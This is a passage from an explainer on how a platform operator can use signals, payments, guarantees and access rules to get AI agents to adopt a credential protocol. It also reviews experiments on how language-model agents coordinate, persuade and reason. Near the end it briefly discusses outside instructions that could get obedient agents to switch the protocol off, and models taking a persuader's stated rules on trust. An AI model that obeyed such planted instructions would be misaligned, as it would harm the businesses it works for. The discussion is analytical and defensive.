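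In the large-population model, the operator never sends a signal, because its promise prevents the shortfall. Koh and colleagues contrast this with the common view that a policymaker must release substantial information to prevent a bad equilibrium.

### Starting without any adopters

In the running example, the promise alone isn't enough to start adoption of a new standard. At a belief of 0.55, an agent gains from adopting only if the average share of adopters is above 72 percent. Even if everyone who reconsiders adopts, a patient agent can expect that average only if about 44 percent have already adopted. Very impatient agents look only at the current share, so they adopt only if it is already above 72 percent.

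When there are no adopters, a patient agent can expect an average share of at most 50 percent, and it needs a belief above 0.594 to adopt. The operator must therefore release information at the start. From a belief of 0.55, the operator's best signal raises the belief to just above 0.594 about 93 percent of the time and otherwise reveals L. If the belief rises, the operator can return to silence and rely on the promise.

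If the operator has announced nothing yet and agents think the two states are equally likely, then by the same calculation it should recommend adoption always in H and just under 68.4 percent of the time in L. Robust one-shot design has the same limit. The two match because a patient agent that adopts first can expect to face every share of adopters from zero to one, with equal weight on each, and the random order in the one-shot test gives an agent the same average.

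So when nobody has adopted the standard yet, the long-run value is again about 8.05. The theorem closes the gap between the best and worst equilibria, but from that starting point even the best equilibrium is worth less than 9. The operator's advantage over the one-shot game is that it can reach 8.05 publicly, whereas a one-time public announcement can approach only 7.2.

An existing base of adopters helps considerably, as the next table shows for patient agents that initially think the states are equally likely.

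| Share that has already adopted | Belief in H needed | How often to recommend adoption in L | Operator's long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.4% | 68.4% | 8.05 |
| 25% | 56.8% | 76.0% | 8.28 |
| 50% | 54.4% | 83.8% | 8.51 |
| 75% | 52.1% | 91.8% | 8.75 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 9.00 |

(The operator can approach these values but not quite reach them.)

A framework vendor that enables the protocol by default could therefore help the operator more than a better message would. The standard would then start near the bottom row, and the operator would have to stop agents from switching it off.

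If adoption is too low for the promise to work, the operator should send its signal immediately. Suppose 30 percent have adopted and the belief is 0.55. A signal sent now has a 97.6 percent chance of raising the belief enough for everyone to adopt. Waiting until half of those adopters have left lowers the chance to 95.1 percent. Koh and colleagues show that gradual disclosure is worse for the same reason.

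Private messages can't improve on the promise once adoption is high enough for the promise to work. Below that level, they might improve on it, but Koh and colleagues give only an upper limit on how much.

### Would software agents fit the model?

Patience is the easiest assumption to meet, because a business that discounts the future at 10 percent a year and reconsiders monthly needs almost exactly the same belief as a perfectly patient one.

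Agents have to reconsider at different times, because if they could all respond at any moment, they might all leave before the operator could send a signal, and the promise could not rule this out. Software makes this a serious risk, because agents can react to the same news within seconds and a vendor's update can change thousands of them together. At a belief of 0.55, a vendor that turned off the standard for a fifth of the population could cut adoption from 60 to 40 percent in one step, below the level at which the promise works.

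The operator could create the necessary delay itself, for example by giving each credential a random renewal date and letting an agent join or leave the protocol only on that date. Koh and colleagues find that the exact form of the delay matters little and that agents can revise their choices very frequently, as long as some delay exists. However, agents under common control should not count as separate members of the population, even if their credentials have different renewal dates.

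The adoption count must be public, accurate and updated often. An operator that counts the agents passing a conformance test knows the total, but it might exaggerate the figure to hide a shortfall, so an auditor should be able to check the count as well as the signals. A monthly count would be too infrequent if many agents could leave between counts.

Switching a protocol off is often easy, but most of the work of adopting it may be one-off engineering. Koh and colleagues show that their result also holds if nobody has adopted at the start, agents can adopt only at random moments, and adoption is permanent. A bad signal then does more harm because an agent can't leave after receiving it. The operator must therefore respond to smaller shortfalls, which makes bad signals rarer.

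Their model also gives every agent the same payoffs. They expect differences between agents to make coordination easier, but don't prove it. Some differences could make full adoption impossible. If one group of sellers would never gain from the protocol, whatever the state and however many others used it, no public signal would persuade that group to adopt it.

There must also be a state in which an agent benefits from adopting alone, as in the one-shot theory, because the chain of reasoning starts from that state. Agents must keep trusting one another's reasoning even after adoption falls unexpectedly. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably a stronger assumption than one-shot designs need. An agent that sees others leave for no good reason may conclude that they don't understand the policy, and so expect the next signal to fail too.

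The promise can still hold when agents learn about the state from other sources. In one variation, agents deciding whether to attack a political regime can see that it has survived so far, which is evidence of its strength, and the policy still works. That case is favourable because the outside news becomes more encouraging the longer the regime survives. A security report that suddenly lowered agents' confidence would be harder to handle.

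### How many agents are enough?

Koh and colleagues also study a finite population, where adoption can fall behind its target by chance, even if every agent intends to adopt, because some agents get their first opportunity late. So the operator will sometimes have to send signals even when nothing has gone wrong.

If agents would benefit from adopting when everyone else joins, the same policy still works approximately for a large enough population. The gap between the best and worst equilibria is provably at most a constant times N^(−1/9), where N is the number of agents. Halving this bound takes 512 times as many agents. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a marketplace with a few hundred businesses is close to the ideal.

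The argument for very large populations does not hold for three agents, because a single late decision moves the adoption share by a third. The operator would do better to let them decide in turn. For sizes in between, neither argument is fully convincing, so an operator should use a policy that leaves each adopter a clear gain.

### When agents cannot change their minds

Many businesses decide only once whether to adopt a protocol, perhaps when they renew a contract. Basak and Zhou study one-time decisions in a very large population. Agents choose one after another without seeing earlier choices, and each has its own noisy estimate of the state. In their model, agents decide whether to attack a regime, which falls if too many do. Attacking corresponds to refusing to adopt the protocol, and the standard takes hold if its readiness is at least as high as the share of agents that refuse.

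The operator divides the agents into equal groups and, before each group decides, publicly announces only whether the standard can still take hold if all the remaining agents adopt it. Basak and Zhou prove that if these announcements are frequent enough, no agent refuses after a positive announcement, at least in equilibria where agents with higher estimates are more willing to adopt.

Each announcement has to persuade only a small group. If the standard is still viable, that group can do only limited damage even if many of its members refuse, so good news makes an agent confident that the standard will survive the group's decisions. This applies to the last group whatever happened earlier, so the group before it can count on the last group, and so on back to the first.

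A few announcements may not be enough. In a two-group example, Basak and Zhou find five equilibria, and in the worst one the standard fails unless its readiness is at least 0.66. But the number of announcements needed can be modest. In the earlier protocol example, agents required a 60 percent chance of success and had estimates accurate to within 0.05. A single pass/fail notice with one cutoff had to fail every protocol with readiness below 0.56. With 16 groups and an announcement before each, every protocol with readiness above zero can take hold.

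That guarantee leaves little room for mistakes when readiness is low. Each of the 16 groups contains 6.25 percent of the agents, so a protocol with a readiness of 0.03 fails if half of one group refuses by accident.

In *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025), agents can choose when to attack but still can't undo an attack. This fits a standard already in use that businesses might permanently abandon for a rival because they expect others to. The operator promises that, on a fixed date soon after agents can first leave, it will issue an alert if the standard can no longer survive.

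Their simplest example has two players, here businesses, and three states. A business that leaves at once earns 1. One that stays for good earns 2 if the standard survives and 0 if it fails. The standard always survives in the good state and always fails in the bad one. In the middle state, it survives only if both businesses stay. A business that waits and then leaves a failing standard earns 1 − *d*, where *d* is the cost of the delay.

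A business's only sensible choices are to leave now or to wait and follow the alert. Waiting and then leaving regardless of the alert is worse than leaving now, and ignoring an alert makes no sense because it means that the standard is certain to fail. If *g* is the probability of the good state and *d* is the cost of delay, a business that waits and follows the alert earns at least 2*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*), even if the other business leaves immediately. This is more than the 1 it would earn by leaving now if *d* is below *g*/(1 − *g*). With a 10 percent chance of the good state, both businesses wait as long as the delay costs less than 0.11, and the standard survives in the middle state.

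The operator would spoil the policy by reassuring both businesses at the start that the state isn't bad. A business that had ruled out the bad state would lose nothing by waiting and then leaving anyway, provided the other business stayed, so its waiting would no longer prove that it meant to follow the alert. Basak and Zhou therefore require agents to think that either choice, staying or leaving, could turn out to be a mistake whatever the others do. Agents must also lose little by waiting a short time, which would not hold if the first businesses to leave could secure scarce places on a rival platform.

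The alert suits an operator that only wants to prevent avoidable failures. It is less useful in the running example, because the operator wants adoption even in state L, where the agents lose by adopting. An operator using the alert honestly would tell the agents to leave whenever the state was L, and would get a value of 6, the same as if it had published the state.

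## Adding payments, guarantees or access rules

If no agent gains by adopting first, the operator can't start adoption with information alone. A payment can give one agent a reason to adopt regardless of what the others do. In the simplest example, the one-state case, an agent gains −1 from adopting if neither of the others adopts, −0.25 if one does and 0.5 if both do. Suppose the agents choose at the same time and the operator can pay any agent that adopts.

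### Three ways to pay

| Scheme | Bonuses (just over) | Total (just over) |
|---|---|---|
| The same public bonus for everyone | 1, 1 and 1 | 3 |
| Public bonuses in a fixed order | 1, 0.25 and 0 | 1.25 |
| Equal private bonuses, with a tiny chance of a very large one | 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.75 |

If every agent is publicly offered the same bonus and it is less than 1, an agent that expects the others to stay out still loses by adopting. The bonus therefore has to exceed 1.

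Most of that money is wasted. A bonus of just over 1 makes agent 1 certain to adopt. Agent 2 would then lose only 0.25 by joining agent 1, so a bonus of just over 0.25 is enough to persuade it. Agent 3 then gains 0.5 by joining both and needs no payment. Economists call this approach *divide and conquer*.

The cheapest scheme attaches a bonus to each of the private numbered messages described earlier, here with a common integer from 0 to 9.

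| Number | Bonus (just over) | How often an agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.625 | 6.7% |
| 3 to 10 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 11 or 12 | 0 | 10% |

A holder of 1 adopts even if it expects to be alone. A holder of 2 is equally likely to be first or second, so without a bonus it would lose (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625 on average. A holder of any number from 3 to 10 is equally likely to be first, second or third, and without a bonus would lose (1 + 0.25 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.25 on average. Holders of 11 and 12 gain without a bonus. Adoption spreads from lower numbers to higher ones, and the bonuses total just over 0.825 on average. With a hundred integers instead of ten, the average total falls to about 0.76, and 98 percent of offers carry the 0.25 bonus.

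Agents need to see the numbers as well as their bonuses. If each agent saw only its own bonus, an agent offered 0.25 would think the others had probably received 0.25 too, and staying out would again be an equilibrium.

No scheme can guarantee full adoption for a total of 0.75 or less if each agent's payment depends only on its own offer and choice. The agents' gains from adopting add up to −0.75 regardless of the order in which they become ready to adopt, so the bonuses must total more than 0.75.

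### Where the savings come from

These payments are direct subsidies for adopting the standard, and they are simpler than many of the contracts in the research. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies a principal that deals separately with many agents whose choices affect one another, including cases where it can't steer them to its preferred equilibrium or can't offer them different contracts. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) presents the general result for games with complementarity. The cheapest public scheme ranks the agents and pays each one what it needs to join those ranked before it, so identical agents receive different payments.

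When agents have a reason to free-ride, planning for the worst equilibrium does not raise the operator's payments. In the earlier case where an agent gained 0.4, 0.15 or −0.1 from adopting, a bonus of just over 0.1 per agent makes adopting worthwhile whatever the others do. The operator would have to pay the same total, just over 0.3, even if it could choose the equilibrium.

Winter (2004) considered a harder problem, in which a firm can't see who worked and can pay only if the whole project succeeds. A platform would face this problem if it could measure the overall fraud rate but not whether each agent checks credentials.

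*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) adds private offers to Winter's model. In its two-worker example, a worker who works always completes their task, and one who shirks completes it with a probability of, say, one-half. The project succeeds only if both tasks are complete. If working costs 1, a worker needs a bonus of 2 when sure that the other will work and 4 when sure that the other will shirk, so guaranteeing effort with public contracts costs just over 6. If private offers leave each worker thinking the other is equally likely to rank before or after them, working raises the chance of success by 3/8 on average. Each worker then needs 8/3, and the total falls to about 5.33. Identical workers receive almost identical bonuses, and the firm should rank workers openly only if their costs are very different, which in this example means that one worker's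 cost is at least four times the other's.

Their firm saves money because the required bonus is the cost of working divided by the worker's effect on success. Averaging the effect before dividing gives a bonus of 2.67, less than 3, the average of 2 and 4. Direct adoption subsidies don't have this property. In the one-state case, uncertainty saves money only because agent 3's gain of 0.5 goes unused when the order is public. If the operator could charge agent 3 almost 0.5 for its credential, the net cost of the public scheme would also be about 0.75. If the gains were −1, −0.6 and −0.2, secrecy would save nothing because both schemes would cost just over 1.8.

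### Choosing whom to pay first

The order matters more when agents affect one another unequally. In the earlier buyer-seller example, the seller's adoption raised the buyer's gain by 0.5, while the buyer's adoption raised the seller's gain by only 0.1. If both still need a bonus, paying the seller to go first makes the total bonus 0.4 lower than paying the buyer to go first. Lester Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* gives a general ranking for games of this kind. The resulting scheme is best under every assumption about equilibrium play that is more pessimistic than maximising the potential, so an operator can use it without assuming that agents will play the worst equilibrium.

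A participant's size can also affect who should be recruited first. Halac describes 2020 work with Kremer and Winter on a firm that raises 10 units of capital from one investor and 20 from another. Both could earn 10 percent safely elsewhere. The project has a one-third chance of success with only the small investor, a two-thirds chance with only the large one, and is certain to succeed with both. If the large investor goes first, the firm must promise it 15 percent and the small one 10 percent, for a total return of 4 units. If the small investor goes first, the firm must promise it 30 percent and the large one 10 percent, for a total of 5. On a marketplace, the equivalent would be to start with a business that handles a large share of the trade.

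The operator may not know each agent's costs. Halac also reports 2024 work with Lipnowski and Rappoport on selling a product that is worth more to each buyer when more people buy it. If the seller offers everyone the same positive price, there is an equilibrium in which nobody buys. The seller can prevent this by offering different buyers different prices, starting near zero. In one example, 56 percent of buyers get a discount and the rest are offered a price of 0.28. Revenue in the worst equilibrium is then about 0.133 per potential buyer, compared with 0.148 if the seller could choose the equilibrium. A platform that sells credentials could use the same pattern of discounts.

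### Unequal pay and secret offers

Once everyone has adopted under the public scheme, agent 1 has gained 1.5, agent 2 0.75 and agent 3 0.5, although all three did the same thing. The businesses behind agents 2 and 3 could reasonably call this unfair. A public lottery for places would give everyone the same chance of the large bonus, but the results would still be unequal. Yuan describes a trilemma in which existing contracts that rule out coordination failure must give up low cost, equal treatment or transparency. Each of the three schemes for the one-state case gives up one of these.

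The scheme also depends on agents' offers staying secret, which is hard to ensure. If agents see one another's offers in the ten-integer scheme, they know whether anyone holds a 1. Nine times out of ten nobody does, and then there is an equilibrium in which they all stay out. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove their offers to one another, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so, and the firm does no better than with public contracts. Each agent shares its offer because the others would otherwise assume it had received the offer most discouraging to them. This may explain why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay, but a platform would struggle to enforce such a rule on agents that share logs or owners.

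Agents must also trust the operator to make offers it has an incentive to withhold. If agents 2 and 3 can't see what agent 1 received, the operator could cut agent 1's bonus without affecting their choices. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide and conquer can't arise in equilibrium with private offers if an agent that receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. Halac and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the principal commits to its scheme. A platform would need the same audits for private offers as for private messages.

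### Combining payments with information

Payments can be rare and still secure full adoption if agents would gain on average from a random place in the order. In the earlier case with gains of −1, 0.2 and 1.4, a public bonus of just over 1 for one agent is enough to secure full adoption. With numbered offers and a hundred integers, the operator needs to pay only holders of 1 and 2, and the total payment averages about 0.018. Morris and colleagues note that a large private bonus with a vanishingly small probability can start the chain of adoption.

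Payments can also improve on persuasion when a first-mover state already exists. In the two-state running example, agents that learn nothing about the state expect to gain −0.3, −0.15 or 0 from adopting. The operator can reveal nothing about the state and publicly offer the first agent just over 0.3, the second just over 0.15 and the third a token amount. All three then adopt in both states. If a unit of payment costs the operator one unit of value, it keeps about 9 − 0.45 = 8.55, compared with 8.05 from the best private messages.

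Revealing nothing is also an information policy, and here it saves the operator money. If the operator revealed the state, it would have to pay 1 + 0.95 + 0.9 = 2.85 for full adoption in L, or about 1.43 on average, and would keep only about 7.6. The bonuses can also reveal the state. If the operator offered them only in L, any agent that received one would know the state was L, and the first agent would need a bonus of 1 instead of 0.3. The operator should therefore set the bonuses before it learns the state, or treat them as messages when it computes the policy.

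Paying is less attractive if the money is hard to raise or some of it is wasted. In this example, persuasion alone is better when the operator must spend more than about 2.1 units to give the agents one unit.

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information*, study the general problem of designing incentives and information together. Each agent's private contract specifies what the agent gets and what it learns about the state and the other contracts. The paper reduces the design to two steps, in which the principal first chooses how likely each ranking of the agents is in each state and then designs the information for one agent at a time. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022), in *On the Joint Design of Information and Transfers*, apply their own results on information design to the team-production version of the problem.

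A sender can use information as a reward when the relationship lasts. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo 2025) studies a sender that deals repeatedly with one receiver and can commit to future messages and payments. There is always a best contract in which the sender pays only after committing to reveal the state from then on, because promising information tomorrow is at least as efficient as paying today. A marketplace might promise free threat reports to agents that keep using the protocol. Luo's result doesn't address coordination, because there is only one receiver.

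### Guarantees

An operator that can count adopters can make the payment depend on how many there are. In the one-state case, it could promise each adopter just over 1 if neither of the others adopts, just over 0.25 if one does, and nothing if both do. Each agent then does better by adopting, whatever the others do, so all three adopt and the operator pays nothing.

This is cheaper than any of the three bonus schemes because those schemes don't let one agent's payment depend on another's choice. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, similarly found that a principal can achieve an efficient outcome if it can make its trade with each agent depend on the other agents' messages.

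In the two-state example, a guarantee also works when the operator reveals nothing about the state. The operator promises an adopter just over 0.3 if it adopts alone, just over 0.15 if one other adopts, and a token amount if both others do. Everyone adopts in both states, and the operator's value is close to 9, the value optimistic design predicted.

The main difficulty is making the promise credible, since the operator would owe money just when the standard was failing. For a thousand agents whose gains from adopting rise steadily from −1 to 0.5 as more of them adopt, the bill would peak at about 167 units, when a third had adopted and each adopter was losing 0.5. The operator could put that amount in escrow with an independent party. The operator would also have to pay out after honest mistakes. With three agents that each accidentally fail to adopt 10 percent of the time, the average payout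 is about 0.15.

The refund must not exceed an adopter's actual loss by much. Otherwise, a business with several agents could enrol one, keep the rest out and profit from the excess. A guarantee also can't secure adoption cheaply for the operator if agents know they would lose even when everyone adopts. For example, if the state is publicly known to be L, the operator would have to pay each agent just over 0.9 after full adoption.

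Platforms have several practical ways to provide such incentives:

- **Fee waivers** work like direct bonuses, but they can't exceed the fees an agent pays. A platform that earns 0.6 from an agent can't give it a bonus of 1 this way.
- **Liability cover** could reimburse adopters for fraud by unverified counterparties. Claims would fall as adoption spread, as with a refund, but the cover wouldn't repay engineering costs. Unusually generous terms might also suggest that the operator expects little fraud, so it should set them before it learns the state.
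- **The operator's own agents** can adopt first. If outside agents value them like any other agents, the operator needs five of its own before the first of three outside agents gains by joining, since that agent needs more than two-thirds of the others to have adopted. One payment agent that handles every transaction might have the same effect.

### Making the standard a condition of access

An operator that controls access can exclude agents that don't adopt the protocol. An agent then no longer has to guess whether the others on the platform will use it.

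The agent must still decide whether to stay. In the one-state case, it stays even if it expects the others to leave, as long as access without them is worth more than 1 to it. This is plausible on an established marketplace with many human customers. On a new platform, most of the value of access may come from the other agents. Everybody leaving can then be an equilibrium, in which case the rule has only moved the coordination problem from adopting to staying.

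The rule can lose much of its value if an agent leaves. In the two-state example, it is worth 9 if all three agents stay but only about 4.9 if one leaves, well below the 8.05 from private messages. The 4.9 doesn't account for the trade the operator loses when the agent leaves.

The rule also applies only on the operator's platform. A business could use the protocol there and switch it off everywhere else, and rival platforms could require incompatible versions. An operator that wants agents elsewhere to adopt the protocol has to persuade them, pay them or work with the platforms they use.

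An agent on the platform could present a credential without checking anyone else's. The operator can test for this by sending invalid credentials and seeing whether the agent rejects them. If skipping the checks saves a business 1 and losing access would cost it 5, the chance of being caught has to be above 20 percent to deter skipping. Bonuses and refunds for adopting need the same tests, since a business could otherwise collect them for a protocol it doesn't really use.

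Persuasion is most useful to an operator that can't exclude agents and has little money to pay them, such as a public registry. It also makes an access rule easier to introduce. If agents know the state is L, access must be worth more than 1 for them to stay whatever the others do. If the operator says nothing about the state, access has to be worth only 0.3. Between those values, an operator with the same access rule keeps every agent by staying silent but may lose them all by publishing the state.

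## Testing whether AI agents behave as the method assumes

Every value given so far for the running example comes from an equilibrium calculation, which assumes that agents update correctly on a published rule, reason through a few steps, and expect the other agents to do the same. No preprint appears to have tested robust information design directly, on people or on AI agents, although economics journals may contain a laboratory study. The existing evidence comes from experiments that test these assumptions separately, mostly in simpler games.

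### Which equilibrium people and models play

Researchers often study this question with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort level and pays for it, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, and the highest one is best for everyone. In the classic experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played a version with seven such equilibria. *The Saga of KPR* (2017), which reviews this and related experiments, concludes that the players' best equilibrium does not reliably predict what they do.

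Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested the theory of global games on people. Groups with exact public information about the payoffs behaved much like groups with noisy private information. With public information, people took the risky joint action more readily than the theory predicts, but less readily than in the equilibrium that would be best for them.

Language models seem to cooperate more than people do, at least in the minimum-effort game. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Ten players each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Each model played 50 simulations of five rounds. Kumar and colleagues class 64 percent of the results as close to the best outcome, in which everyone chooses 10. They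 put typical human effort at about 3 to 4 after five to ten rounds.

A robust designer plans for the worst case, so it would not have counted on the cooperation these models usually achieved. Suppose the players can choose only 0 or 10. Choosing 10 gains a player 10 if all nine others do the same, and loses it 10 otherwise. In any order, the first nine players to choose 10 each lose 10 and the last gains 10. The total is −80, so the outcome fails the ordering test by a wide margin.

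The models' cooperation also depended on the incentives. In a game about sharing a common resource and another about contributing to a public good, players do better individually by being selfish, and only 0.5 and 2.4 percent of results, respectively, were close to the best outcome for the group. The results suggest that many models will choose a good equilibrium when there is one. However, the players knew all the payoffs and didn't have to infer anything from a message.

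Models also sometimes fail to play any equilibrium. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which each player starts with 40 and can pay towards a shared target. If the group misses the target, there is a known probability that the players lose whatever they have left. When that probability is below one half, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay. Even so, players paid in every game with four of the five models tested, and in 80 percent of games with the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna.

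When the probability was between one half and 1, groups could gain by reaching the target together. In all 40 of Qwen3-235B's games, the players still ended up worse off on average than if nobody had paid, because they paid and missed the target. The same happened in 93 percent of Grok 4.20's games, because its players overpaid, but in none of the games played by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An operator therefore can't treat the worst equilibrium as a lower limit on how well its agents will do. These mistakes mostly involve contributing too much. That would help an operator at launch, but businesses that lose money by adopting may soon leave.

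Groups of models can also settle on a shared choice without central direction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents meet repeatedly in pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same name. The populations converged on one name, and a committed minority could later shift them to another. An operator might use its own agents as such a minority. But the naming game has no safe option like staying out of a standard, so it doesn't show how many committed adopters a costly protocol would need.

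*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) may be the closest work to a global game with language models. It uses language models to simulate the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank. Given the bank's actual balance sheet, standard theory allows two equilibria, one in which 24 percent of depositors withdraw and one in which all of them do. The theory doesn't determine which will occur, so the simulation models how depositors influence one another.

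### Models as senders and as receivers

Some research on Bayesian persuasion with language models measures how well they persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had various models argue for claims from debate datasets. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 persuaded more effectively, and reinforcement learning greatly improved even a 3-billion-parameter model.

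Their evaluations always used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, as the receiver. To check that it was a reasonable stand-in, 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts, and their judgements indicated that its beliefs generally moved in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. An operator also needs to know whether its agents can work out a probability from a published rule. The evaluations don't test this, because they measured opinions on debate topics, which have no correct probability to compare with.

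Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer to the operator's problem in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*. They use language models as both sender and receiver in cases about recommendation letters, courtrooms and law enforcement. Their method gives the receiver the sender's rule and repeatedly improves each model's prompt against the other's until neither can do much better. The results match the theory in the classic examples. This shows that models can play the equilibrium of a persuasion game with suitable prompts, but an operator can't rewrite the prompts of other businesses' agents.

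Models without such tuning often accept a rule that someone simply states to them. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a persuader that states how often it lies. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that the seller lies about bad cars 80 percent of the time. The seller then describes the car and shows by calculation why the buyer should accept. Across 100 scenarios and five receiving models, GPT-5 won acceptance 98 percent of the time with this method and 63 percent of the time with a simple appeal.

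He and colleagues attribute the improvement to Bayesian reasoning. But nothing bound the persuader to the percentages it gave. It knew the facts and wanted acceptance, so a fully rational receiver would have had no reason to believe what it said about its own honesty. The high acceptance rate suggests that models tend to take a stated rule on trust, which would help dishonest operators as well as honest ones. The study also tested only one receiver at a time, so no receiver had to predict what another would do.

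Wording can matter even if the rule stays the same. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, model framing as a shift in the receiver's prior belief, which the receiver then updates in the usual way. They prove that under a fixed information policy, a tiny shift in the prior can suddenly change the sender's payoff.

The three-number policy worth 7.95 would fail if an alarming or reassuring phrase lowered the agents' prior belief in H from 50 to 49 percent, because holders of 2 would stop adopting and the chain would break. The more cautious version, worth 7.50, works as long as the prior is at least about 44 percent. Dütting and colleagues also show that if the sender recalculates the best policy for each wording, its payoff changes smoothly. An operator could do this by having test agents read the introduction to the message and then asking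 them how likely they think H is.

### How far models follow a chain of reasoning

Under the three-number policy, a holder of 3 adopts only after three steps of reasoning. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested models on up to ten steps. In one of their four games, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points. A player receives what it asks for, plus 24 points if it asks for exactly 2 less than the other player. Someone who expects a request of 70 should ask for 68, someone who expects 68 should ask for 66, and so on, so each request shows how many steps the player took. Zhang and Sarkar altered well-known games and built a new one because models may have memorised the published solutions.

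When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave exactly the right answer in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 percent. It calculated the individual steps correctly, but beyond four steps it usually stopped one short. These models should therefore be able to handle three numbers, but the 15 or so that an operator needs when H occurs 1 percent of the time are beyond the range tested.

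Taking too many reasoning steps counts as an error in Zhang and Sarkar's games, but it would do no harm in the operator's, because once an agent has found a reason to adopt, further reasoning of this kind can only add adopters.

It is less clear whether models expect the same reasoning from others. Zhang and Sarkar also gave the models 30 of an opponent's past choices and let them infer how deeply the opponent reasoned. Even when the choices were clear enough to reveal this, the models' accuracy was 81 to 91 percent in the game with requests of 50 to 70 points but below 3 percent in a bargaining game.

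In these trials, Sonnet's written reasoning addressed what the opponent expected Sonnet to do only 6 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek. All four models were more accurate when their reasoning addressed this. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that prompting models to think about other players' beliefs brought them closer to the best outcome, but asking them to reason step by step made no difference.

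Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Kader and Lee (2024), which found that reasoning models take about three steps in guessing games without being told how many to take, while people take fewer than two. If so, a typical model could take just enough steps to follow the three-number policy, but many people would stop at 1 or 2.

An agent's starting assumption may matter as much as the number of steps it reasons through. An agent that starts by assuming nobody will adopt needs all three steps to adopt after receiving a 3. One that starts by assuming everyone will follow the recommendation needs only one step, and it would also follow the plain recommendations of an optimistic design. Zhang and Sarkar's games don't show which assumption a model would start from on a marketplace.

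### When copies move together

Many businesses will run their agents on the same few models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly such agents behave. The study gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant or a different one.

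| How often two participants gave the same answer | People | Two copies of one model | Average over all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model are therefore good at matching each other's choices, and they also respond to incentives. But they make little use of the fact that they are copies. When matching was rewarded, telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by less than 2 percentage points.

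This limits what the operator can conclude about the worst equilibrium. If three copies always acted alike and knew it, they would in effect be one player, like agents that a single vendor controls. The matching experiments don't show that models reason this way. The experiments also had no safe option, so they leave open whether copies that reliably match each other would all adopt or all stay out.

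Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to test how well models understand a teammate. All three observers of a teammate were wrong together far more often than independent errors would produce. For Claude Opus 5.5, joint errors were 1.66 times as common as expected from the difficulty of the cases and the model's accuracy. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess.

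Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models both made an error, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a population is.

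Shared circumstances can also make agents behave alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a financial market in which all the traders started with the same portfolios. They reached their cash or inventory limits at about the same time and reacted alike, whichever model they used. Businesses on a marketplace that have similar costs and all read the same public notice might also react alike.

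Suppose each of three invited agents adopts 90 percent of the time in state H. If they choose independently, all three adopt in 73 percent of launches and none adopts in 0.1 percent. If they always make the same choice, all three adopt in 90 percent of launches and none adopts in 10 percent. The operator's average value is slightly higher when they always make the same choice, 10.8 instead of 10.4, but it is a hundred times as likely that no agent adopts. An operator that gets only one launch may care more about that risk than about the average.

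Numbered messages make exact copies of a model less likely to all act the same way, because each copy may receive a different number. But if a model misunderstands what a 2 means, every copy that receives a 2 may make the same mistake. The three-number policy can tolerate a few independent failures, but not shared failures like this one.

### Obeying, ignoring or distrusting the operator

An agent might adopt the protocol just because the platform told it to. If most agents did this, the operator wouldn't need carefully designed messages, and anyone else who could send convincing instructions might get the agents to switch the protocol off. He and colleagues found that small models tended to accept proposals too readily, while large models rejected appeals that gave no good reason.

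Agents might also distrust the recommendation. Developers train their agents to ignore instructions that outsiders hide in web pages, agent cards and other material. An agent that follows this training strictly could mistake the operator's message for such an attack. No study cited here measures how often this happens.

We can't tell from theory either whether agents will follow their recommendations. In the equilibrium described earlier, they ignore them. Whitmeyer also gives a game with one equilibrium in which two agents follow their recommendations and another in which both do the opposite.

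Three simple tests can distinguish reasoning about payoffs from obedience and distrust. In each, the agent's owner gives the true state in the agent's instructions, and the recommendation arrives through the platform's usual channel.

| State the owner gives | Platform's recommendation | Best choice | What the other choice would suggest |
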